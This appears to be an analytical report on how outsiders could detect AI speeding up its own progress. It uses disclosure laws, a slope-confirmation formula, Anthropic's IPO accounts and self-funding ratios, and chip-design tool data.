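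These reports may become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) explains. Quarterly reports would remain the default. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. If a company switched to semiannual reports, that early sale could take more than seven months to appear.

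Private companies don't have to file these reports, so their revenue figures come out when they or their investors choose. To go public, a company has to file a prospectus, as Anthropic has done, which can end a long publication delay by revealing years of accounts at once. According to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*, under the SEC's proposal a company would state in its registration statement, filed before listing, whether it will report quarterly or half-yearly, so an AI company could choose to publish fewer data points from the start.

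No comparable deadline applies to AI's part in chip design. The big vendors of EDA tools, the software for designing and checking chips, are listed companies and report their sales every quarter. But they can mostly choose whether to disclose how many customers use the AI features and what those customers gain from them, and they are more likely to publish a total, such as the number of AI-assisted tape-outs, when it is impressive.

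AI companies are similarly free to choose when to publish data on internal productivity, and the delays can be long. Google had been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for over a year when it announced the agent in May 2025. OpenAI's record of experiments per researcher begins in January 2025, but the version that includes the August 2026 peak came out at least 19 months later. Publishing an old series helps with confirmation because observers get many data points at once, but the company can see how the series turned out before deciding whether to publish it.

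New laws on advanced AI require very little of the data needed to close this gap. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
| What the public gets | A report when a company deploys a new model | A report when a company deploys a new model | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
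| What officials get | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | A fuller report when a company puts a model on the EU market, with later updates |
| Figures on researcher productivity | Not required | Not required | Not required for the public |

The main rules in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, and excludes access given mainly for development or testing. A company can therefore use a model for its own research indefinitely before the public report is due. A company that already puts the required information in its system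 or model cards (the documents that accompany a release) complies with the reporting duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The confidential summaries cover only the catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company could report low risk every quarter without mentioning that AI had doubled the pace of its research. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The state's annual public report, due from January 2027, covers safety incidents but not these summaries.

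New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Companies can already register with the state, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November. The amended text from the New York State Senate gives officials more control over timing than SB 53 does, because the state office must agree to any other schedule for a developer's summaries. In California, the developer can specify another reasonable schedule itself. New York's annual public report, which starts in 2028, may also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. It could therefore include some general findings on internal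 use, but the summaries themselves are exempt from public records requests.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California and New York both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If developers materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This could still help outsiders, because if a company's framework includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Anthropic's does, a change to that threshold should become public within a month. But the laws don't require companies to include such a threshold.

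### Confirmation time

Once the numbers are public, observers have to decide whether a trend has really become steeper. The slope of a trend is how much the number rises each year. Its standard error is the typical size of the mistake in estimating that slope from noisy data. For evenly spaced points it is approximately

SE = s × √12 / (T × √n)

where s is the noise (how far a typical point lies from the trend line), T is the length of the record in years, and n is the number of points. The √12 appears because points spread evenly over T years have a variance in time of about T²/12. A longer record helps twice over, since it usually contains more points and the same noise tilts a long line less than a short one.

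Take a capabilities index like Epoch AI's ECI. Assume that it normally rises 15 points a year, that the noise is 3 points, and that companies release eight models a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. After 7.5 months, or 0.62 years, there are about five models:

SE = 3 × 3.46 / (0.62 × √5) ≈ 7.5 points a year

If the slope has doubled, it is 15 points a year above the baseline. That is two standard errors, which by convention is just enough to distinguish the change from noise. If progress has become only 1.3 times as fast, the slope is 4.5 points a year higher, and observers need about 17 months to detect the change.

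To find the wait for any series, set the extra slope, d, equal to two standard errors and write k for the number of points a year. This gives

T³ = 48 × s² / (k × d²)

The table applies this to three series, all with assumed values. Growth in revenue and chip performance is given in doublings, so 0.4 doublings a year means chip performance doubles every 2.5 years.

| Series | Normal slope per year | Noise | Points a year | Wait if the slope doubles | Wait if it rises 1.3-fold |
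|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | 15 points | 3 points | 8 | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Quarterly revenue | 2 doublings | 0.2 doublings | 4 | 6 months | 13 months |
| Chip performance | 0.4 doublings | 0.3 doublings | 1 | 3 years | 6.7 years |

Feedback through chip design is slow to become visible because there is only one new generation a year and the noise is large compared with a year's normal improvement. Pooling five independent chips a year from several designers would cut the wait from three years to about 21 months, provided that AI began to help all the designers at about the same time.

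Because T is cubed in the formula, doubling the number of data points a year shortens the wait by only about a fifth, while halving the noise shortens it by 37%. If a company reported its revenue twice a year instead of four times, the wait to confirm a 1.3-fold rise in growth would increase from 13 months to almost 17.

All of these waits are underestimates. The formula treats the baseline as known, but observers have to estimate it from earlier data, which are also noisy. If the record before the change is only as long as the record after it, the wait grows by about 25%, so 7.5 months becomes 9.4. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, because even when the slope has doubled, chance will push the estimate below it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, observers would have to wait roughly 25% longer still.

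The formula is least reliable with few points. The six-month wait for revenue rests on two quarterly figures, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, which leaves no way to judge the noise. If observers had to estimate the noise in chip design from three generations alone, the conventional threshold would be nearly 13 standard errors instead of 2. They would need about five generations, or five years, to confirm a doubling. For the capabilities index, the same correction raises the wait from 7.5 months to about 10.

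A loop is also unlikely to double the slope overnight, because AI's help probably starts small and grows. A 5% increase in the slope of the capabilities index would take more than four and a half years to stand out, and by then the loop would probably have become much stronger or faded away. So a faster trend, once confirmed, would probably reflect the loop's recent strength, and the loop may have begun much earlier.

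Adding the working time gives a rough total for each loop. Under the assumptions above, a research-labor loop that doubled the pace of progress would show up in test scores after about 10 to 17 months, if companies published the scores on release. A 1.3-fold speed-up would take 20 to 26 months to show up. AI-designed improvements would take one to three years to reach a chip in volume production, and observers would then need at least three more years to confirm that chip performance was improving twice as fast.

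Measuring revenue growth takes two sales totals, so a 1.3-fold rise in that growth would be visible after roughly 15 to 17 months, including 40 days for the company to file its report. This covers only the first link in the loop, from better AI to more revenue. If the revenue then bought enough compute to make AI progress 1.3 times as fast, the speedup would be visible in test scores about two to five years after the better model went on sale.

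## Reading company accounts for the revenue loop

Company accounts are the main source for checking whether sales pay for chips and research. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). A week later, it amended the filing to add third-quarter results and a warning that the company might soon meet its own definition of AI-driven acceleration. The two filings make Anthropic the best case for testing the method.

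### Six lines to read in order

The lines below follow the money from customers to chips.

| Line | Question it answers | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | How much do customers pay? | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | How much of that goes on running models for them? | $2.4 billion |
| Research and training | How much does developing new models cost? | $9.7 billion |
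| Operating cash flow | Did the business take in more cash than it used? | $3.9 billion |
| Cash raised and held | How much have investors put in, and how much is left? | $141.1 billion raised, $131.7 billion held |
| Future commitments | How much has the company promised to spend? | $441 billion to about $800 billion, depending on who is counting |

This list omits the best-known figure in the prospectus, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Of that, $72.4 billion came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. No cash left the company, so this part of the loss is irrelevant to whether sales pay for compute.

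### Revenue and run rate

Before the prospectus, most public figures for Anthropic's sales were annualized run rates, meaning the revenue of a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts one such figure, $65 billion a year, back to about $5.4 billion a month.

When a company is growing this quickly, its run rate is far above what customers have paid over the past year. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue for those two years was $386 million and $4.6 billion. The run rate reached $47 billion by late May 2026, close to the $46 billion a year implied by second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. But customers paid less than $20 billion over the 12 months to June.

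A run rate is useful for detecting a loop because it picks up a change within weeks, but it overstates annual revenue if a good month does not repeat. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little notice.

Audited revenue is more reliable because outside accountants have checked it against the company's records. In Anthropic's prospectus, the annual accounts are audited but the results for the first nine months of 2026 are not, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Auditors have therefore checked the $4.6 billion from 2025 but not yet the $33.2 billion from 2026, which matters much more for the revenue loop.

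Anthropic told investors in October that its third-quarter revenue had been $16.8 billion, and many articles repeated that number. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the figure in the amended filing is $16,956 million. The difference is under 1% and doesn't affect the argument, but the later figure is the one to use.

### Compute costs against revenue

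Anthropic reports a single expense for compute and infrastructure, which covers both serving customers and research. The table compares this expense with revenue. The half-year totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter cost comes from Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Some of the other quarterly costs are approximate because they are calculated from those totals and from published ratios and growth rates.

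| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

In early 2025, the company's compute cost two and a half times its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice the cost of compute. In the year to that quarter, revenue grew almost 15-fold and compute costs grew 4-fold. The falling ratio of compute costs to revenue shows only what the company could afford.

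The increase in compute costs per extra dollar of revenue is more informative. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents per extra dollar. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents per extra dollar. We would expect roughly this pattern if compute spending followed revenue with a delay of about a quarter.

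Some of the jump in compute costs came from higher prices, though. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. The rise in costs therefore overstates how much computing power the company added.

Anthropic also had personnel costs of $1.7 billion in the third quarter, up from $489 million a year earlier. Dina notes that $1.1 billion of this was stock-based pay, which required no cash from customers or anyone else at the time.

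### The self-funding ratio

A single number can summarize the first three lines:

self-funding ratio = (revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ research and training spend

Above 1, what customers leave behind would cover the whole research budget. Below 1, somebody else has to pay for part of it. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the ratio was

(16.3 − 2.4) ÷ 9.7 ≈ 1.4

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. It can't all be compute, because Anthropic's entire compute expense for the half-year was $8.9 billion, and some of that went to serving customers. It is probably the company's full research and development expense, including pay, which is the right figure for the ratio.

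A year earlier the ratio was roughly 0.1. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose 135%, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, leaving about $140 million of the $1.16 billion in sales. Anthropic's total operating costs and compute bill imply research spending of between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion. Even across that range, the change in the ratio over one year is very large.

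Anthropic ended the half-year with an operating loss of $693 million despite a ratio of 1.4, because it spent almost $5 billion on other things, such as sales and administration. The ratio shows whether revenue from customers could cover research if the company put research first.

The ratio also depends heavily on what a company counts as a cost of serving customers. Anthropic's figures imply that it kept 85 cents of each dollar, which matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), a Futurum Group analyst note from before the prospectus became public, puts the margin at roughly 50%. With that margin and the same research budget, the ratio would be 0.8. The margin may have improved quickly, or the two sources may classify the same costs differently.

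The ratio depends partly on how Anthropic classifies the cost of selling through cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly found that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. If the clouds keep 20 cents of every dollar and Anthropic lists this as a sales expense, reclassifying it as a cost of serving customers would reduce the ratio's numerator by about $1.3 billion and lower the ratio to 1.3. For the ratio to fall to 1 with research spending unchanged, the true cost of serving customers would have to be $6.6 billion, nearly three times the reported figure.

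### Comparing other developers

Few other AI developers publish enough to calculate the ratio. Two exceptions are the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), which both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI used their IPO documents to estimate how much they spend on research compute. The table uses the revenue, gross margins and research costs from those documents.

| Company and period | Revenue | Left after serving customers | Research and training | Ratio |
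|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | About $0.14 billion | $1.3–2.2 billion | About 0.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $13.9 billion | $9.7 billion | 1.4 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $12 million | $180 million | 0.07 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 95 million yuan | 1.59 billion yuan | 0.06 |

So investors paid for almost all the research at all three companies in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 ratio is the exception, and it covers only six months.

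OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses an audited 2025 statement made public through the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. Without a breakdown of those costs, we can only divide revenue by all operating costs, a cruder measure that gives 0.38. Anthropic's ratio was about 0.46 in 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates from before the prospectus, and 0.96 in the first half of 2026.

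Even revenue is not quite comparable between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on another company's cloud as its own revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud a share. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales and did not pay for the compute. On a $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI $20, though both might keep $20. Unlike comparisons of revenue alone, the self-funding ratio mostly avoids this problem because it subtracts the cost of serving customers.

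Google and Meta are harder still to assess, because both earn most of their money from advertising and can spend the profits on data centers and model training without selling any AI or raising more from investors. An observer therefore can't calculate a self-funding ratio for AI from their published accounts. Todd leaves Gemini out of a revenue comparison in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. AI also improves the older business, for example by choosing better advertisements. If that raises profits, and the companies spend those profits on more chips, there is a revenue loop that shows up only in the advertising figures. An observer could easily miss it, or could credit AI with money that search advertising would have earned anyway.

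SpaceX's accounts pose a similar problem because they combine AI with rockets and satellites. SpaceX also rents out compute, and Kahn lists SpaceXAI among Anthropic's largest suppliers. So part of what Anthropic's customers pay goes to a rival developer, which can use it to train competing models. The loop can pass from one company to another, and neither company's accounts would show all of it.

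### Cash flow, and the $141 billion

Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Tully subtracts $482 million of capital spending to get a free cash flow of about $3.45 billion (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because some expenses, such as stock-based pay, use no cash.

Some of that cash may not have come from customers. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest over the first nine months of the year on money that mostly came from investors, and US accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow. An observer looking for the revenue loop should subtract that interest.

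Cash flow will also become harder to interpret. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and record the cost as capacity became available, but now increasingly leases equipment directly. It has $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom alone. If these count as finance leases, most of each payment will appear under financing instead of operating cash flow. Anthropic could then appear to generate more cash from its operations while paying just as much for chips.

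*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the company raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and so had spent very little money. This is right about investors' money. Since its founding, Anthropic had used up about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers. But its operating costs were $17 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, and customers covered most of them.

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion of the $141.1 billion in the first half of 2026, so it had little time to spend most of the money. Excluding that amount and the half-year's free cash flow suggests that Anthropic began 2026 with about $17 billion of the $30 billion it had raised by then, ignoring smaller cash movements. Investors had therefore covered roughly $13 billion of spending by the end of 2025, and the business then generated $3.5 billion of free cash flow in six months. If sales began paying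 for development at Anthropic, the change came around the start of 2026, judging by the accounts.

Published totals for Anthropic's cash differ. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Parekh gives $131.7 billion, perhaps because they treat some holdings differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, but this includes a credit line that Anthropic has not used. These figures predate the November IPO, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing holders sold a small part of the shares on offer, and Anthropic receives nothing from those sales.

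### Why the commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion

People reading the same company's filings have published very different totals for what it has promised to spend, mainly because they counted different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
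| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases, at most |
| About $800 billion | All compute deals in the October prospectus, as Parekh and Mowshowitz read it |
| $895 billion | Purchases and leases signed up to and after September 30, from the first amendment |
| $901 billion | The same, from the November 10 amendment |

The first figure comes from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Tully's $441 billion, which appeared in a Fortune headline, is 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion in total. The other 30% accounts for $189 billion of the gap between Tully's figure and $800 billion. The remaining $170 billion or so presumably comes from deals outside those contracts.

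For the revenue loop, the timing of Anthropic's compute commitments matters more than their total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest falls almost entirely between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in payments due. Its annualized third-quarter compute costs are about $40 billion, so it has already arranged for compute spending to rise by about three quarters, and customers will not cover that spending unless sales keep growing. This comparison is loose because payments and accounting costs can fall in different periods. A commitment is good evidence of what a company expects to sell, but not that the sales have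 happened, and Anthropic will receive the compute only as its suppliers deliver it.

### Circular deals

Some of the money behind these commitments comes from the companies that will receive it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's chips. The developer gets computing power, and the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales. Both companies' accounts grow, but the revenue loop has not operated, because no customer has paid for any AI.

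In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, and Anthropic pledged to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's new investment could cover at most a quarter of that spending, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors. Similarly, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, also a major shareholder.

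These deals inflate the supplier's revenue more directly than the developer's. A developer's revenue becomes circular when its investors also buy its models. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. Much of that revenue is still paid by outside customers, businesses that use Claude through the two clouds. But outsiders can't subtract the circular part from Anthropic's revenue, because Anthropic doesn't report how much it earns through each cloud or how much the cloud companies buy for themselves.

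Chip makers have also begun to support their customers' borrowing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion arrangement, so lenders can finance the chips with less worry about Anthropic's future sales. Support of this kind lets a company get compute before it earns the revenue to pay for it, but Anthropic still has to make the payments.

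### Would investors have paid anyway?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $110.8 billion from financing and spent $8.9 billion on compute. The financing alone could have paid for that compute 12 times over. Customers' payments may have covered the cost in the accounts, but the company's compute spending did not depend on them.

Sales could still have mattered by persuading investors to provide the cash. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, when its run rate had reached $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The reverse happened on a smaller scale in October. After Anthropic told investors that its quarterly growth had slowed to 45%, Parekh reported that some of them were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion, which suggests that sales affected how they valued the company.

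But investors have also paid for much AI development without much revenue to support it. They financed OpenAI when its sales covered 38% of its costs, and MiniMax and Zhipu when their self-funding ratios were below 0.1. Higher sales probably helped Anthropic raise more money on better terms, but nobody knows how much it would have raised with half the sales.

Strauss and O'Reilly say that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. It would therefore have ordered much of the compute for the second quarter of 2026 by mid-2025, when its revenue was under $0.8 billion a quarter. The compute ended up costing $5.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue at the time of the order could not have covered that, so it must have relied on investors and its own forecasts.

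The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter is better evidence for the loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it could always pay its bills. Sales then rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than the $10.9 billion that Anthropic had projected to investors. In the next quarter it paid a premium for compute it had not reserved, and these short-term purchases were larger than the rise in its compute costs. Anthropic probably made them because customers wanted more than the company had planned for.

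This evidence puts the revenue loop at or near level 2. Anthropic probably bought more compute than it would have with lower sales. But most of the extra compute may have gone to serving paying customers, in which case little of the money reached research. Anthropic's filings don't settle this because they don't disclose how much contracted capacity is in use or what it is used for.

Economists have argued about a more general version of this problem for decades. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, studied whether US manufacturers invest more when they have more cash of their own. They estimated an equation of the form

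investment = a + b × Q + c × cash flow

with investment and cash flow both measured relative to the firm's capital. Q is the stock market's value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. It stands for how profitable investors expect new investment to be, so c should capture the effect of cash itself. For firms that paid out little in dividends, and so probably needed all the cash they could get, an extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents more investment. For firms that paid high dividends, it was about 23 cents. The authors concluded that firms with limited access to outside money invest according to what they earn.

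Kaplan and Zingales (1997) challenged this in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* They read the annual reports of the 49 low-dividend firms and found that in 85% of the firm-years, the firm could have raised or used more money to invest. The firms that seemed least constrained had the strongest link between cash and investment. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied that the 49 firms were too similar to sort reliably. Even so, a large c isn't enough to show that a firm needs its own cash.

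In *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, Erickson and Whited (2000) found a different weakness. Q relies on the stock market's valuation of a firm, which is an imperfect guide to its prospects, and high cash flow often signals good prospects that Q misses. Once they corrected for errors in Q, the effect of cash flow on investment disappeared.

That objection is especially strong for AI, because a better model raises revenue and also makes the next model look like a better investment. Revenue and compute would both rise even if none of the revenue paid for compute. Compute also produces revenue. Todd doubts that Anthropic could sustain its growth of early 2026, because there was not enough compute to serve the customers. Running the equation on Anthropic's seven published quarters would give a large c, but that would not show whether revenue was funding compute.

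A better test needs a change in cash that is unrelated to the investment's prospects. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont 1997) uses the collapse in oil prices in 1986, when oil companies also cut investment in their businesses outside oil, whose prospects had not obviously changed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a slump in advertising. If Google and Meta then reduced their AI spending while demand for AI stayed strong, it would show that AI development depends on the companies' own cash. That would be good evidence about funding from older businesses, but not about revenue from AI. For Anthropic, the best available substitute is to compare unexpected sales with changes in compute orders over several years, but it began publishing quarterly figures only a few weeks ago.

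### Has the money bought more compute?

If the revenue loop were speeding up AI as a whole, the world's supply of AI chips should be growing faster than before, but so far it isn't. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

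Revenue growth, by contrast, has sped up. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This suggests that something besides money is holding back supply. It doesn't rule out a revenue loop, because growth of sixfold a year was easier from the small base of 2023, and chip production might have slowed even more without AI sales.

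The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* points to delays in connecting data centers to the grid and to shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. Packaging joins processors and memory into a working unit, and an AI chip without enough fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

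More money can eventually relieve these shortages by paying for factories and power lines, but until then it mainly raises prices. Todd notes that the cost of renting AI chips has historically fallen about 30% a year, but had recently risen 30% in four months. If a developer's compute spending rises 77% in a quarter, as Anthropic's did, and the average price it pays rises 30%, it gets only 36% more compute.

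A company can still get more compute by outbidding others. Anthropic's compute costs quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Even if the average price it paid had risen 30%, its compute would have tripled, growing faster than worldwide chip sales. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of compute at Anthropic and OpenAI to their revenue and funding, and expected both to keep outpacing the world total in 2026. This is the clearest sign that more money leads to more compute, though it does not show how much of the money came from customers rather than investors.

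AI companies can increase their compute only so much by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI lab and Meta's together probably used less than half. If their combined share was 45%, taking over every other AI chip in the world would multiply their compute by 2.2. That one-time gain equals a little over ten months of growth at the current rate for chip sales.

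## Reading design-tool and chip data for the hardware loop

AI companies also get more computing power for their money when chips improve, and AI may be helping to improve them. Company accounts don't show that help. Outsiders can see what the companies that sell EDA tools report about how customers use AI, and they can see the prices and specifications of finished chips. Hardly anything is public about the years between the use of those tools and the finished chip.

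### Where AI enters a chip design

The stages below overlap, and verification in particular runs alongside most of the others.

| Stage | What engineers do | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide what calculating units and memory the chip needs and how they connect | AI helps to search through options, but people make the main choices |
| Logic | Write code that describes what the circuits do | Agents draft and edit the code |
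| Verification | Simulate the design and hunt for bugs | AI writes tests, chooses which to run and traces failures to their causes |
| Layout | Turn the code into circuits and arrange them on the silicon | Optimization tools search for arrangements that save power, space or time |
| Tape-out | Run the final physical checks and send the design to the factory | Conventional software still does the checks, though agents can run it and repair faults |

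Engineers write a chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the chip on each clock cycle. Anirudh Devgan, chief executive of the chip-design software company Cadence, told investors in February 2026 that this stage had been mostly manual, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *益華電腦 (CDNS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Layout has been heavily automated for decades, so it has less manual work left for AI to take over.

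Knowing how long each stage takes helps in judging a vendor's claims. Synopsys (2026), Cadence's main rival, announced agents that cut debugging cycle time by up to 40% in initial results. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in chip development run with the Wilson Research Group. If debugging takes 40% of verification time, it takes 24 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.8 months of a 24-month project. Cutting that by 40% would save about 1.9 months, or 8% of the project, but only if no other task delays the tape-out.

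### Optimization tools and language-model agents

EDA companies were selling AI years before they had agents. Synopsys's DSO.ai is built around reinforcement learning. It runs the layout tools many times with different settings, scores each result on power, speed and area, and shifts toward the settings that score well. Cadence's Cerebrus automates a similar search. A language-model agent reads a specification, writes RTL code, runs a simulator, reads the error messages and tries again, which is closer to how an engineer works.

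Language-model agents are better evidence of a feedback loop than search tools such as DSO.ai. A company can put a better language model into a chip-design agent as soon as one comes out, so progress in general AI carries over to chip design. A better language model does not improve DSO.ai's reinforcement-learning search. A chip that engineers tuned with reinforcement learning in 2021 is therefore good evidence that AI can help design chips, but weak evidence that recent AI progress is speeding up chip design.

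Agents are also very new. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, said the company was working on DSO.ai around 2017 and on assistants and generative features in the past three years (StatementDog's *新思科技 (SNPS) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August 2026 call). In March, Synopsys (2026) described the same sequence and said it was now building the agent stage. In late July, Synopsys (2026) said that customers were still evaluating the agents and that it planned to release them in the second half of the year. The AI chips running in data centers by then can have gained almost nothing from these agents, because the chips had been designed long before.

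### What Synopsys and Cadence report

Cadence said in early 2026 that customers had used its AI in over 1,000 tape-outs. The figure appeared in an announcement about ChipStack, its new agent, but it covers the company's older optimization tools and assistants. Synopsys reported nearly 5,000 active users of its AI assistants at the largest chip companies, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of its December 2025 call. By August 2026, Synopsys also had more than 30 customer projects involving agents.

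A count of tape-outs measures how widely customers use AI, but not how much AI helps them. A team that uses Cerebrus to cut a single block's power by 1% adds one to the total, and so does a team whose agents write and test half of the chip. A cumulative total also can't fall, even if customers stop using the tool, and it means little unless we know how many chips the same customers taped out without AI. A more useful report would give the number of months and engineers a team needed for each chip, next to the same figures for its previous chip of similar size.

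Vendors do publish some gains, mostly for single tasks:

| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 times the productivity, from Cadence | Various tasks with ChipStack, including writing design code, building tests and debugging |
| 4 times the productivity, from Cadence | A tape-out by Samsung's US team using Cerebrus AI Studio |
| 30% more efficient layout, from Cadence | Moving existing designs with AI at one electronics and electric-vehicle company |
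| Up to 50 times less time to tested RTL code, from Synopsys | A verification agent that it demonstrated with Nvidia in July 2026 |

The Samsung figure is the most useful because it is about a finished design, but a fourfold productivity gain could mean a quarter of the engineers, a quarter of the time or four times as many layouts tried. An "up to" figure is the best result, and the average could be much lower.

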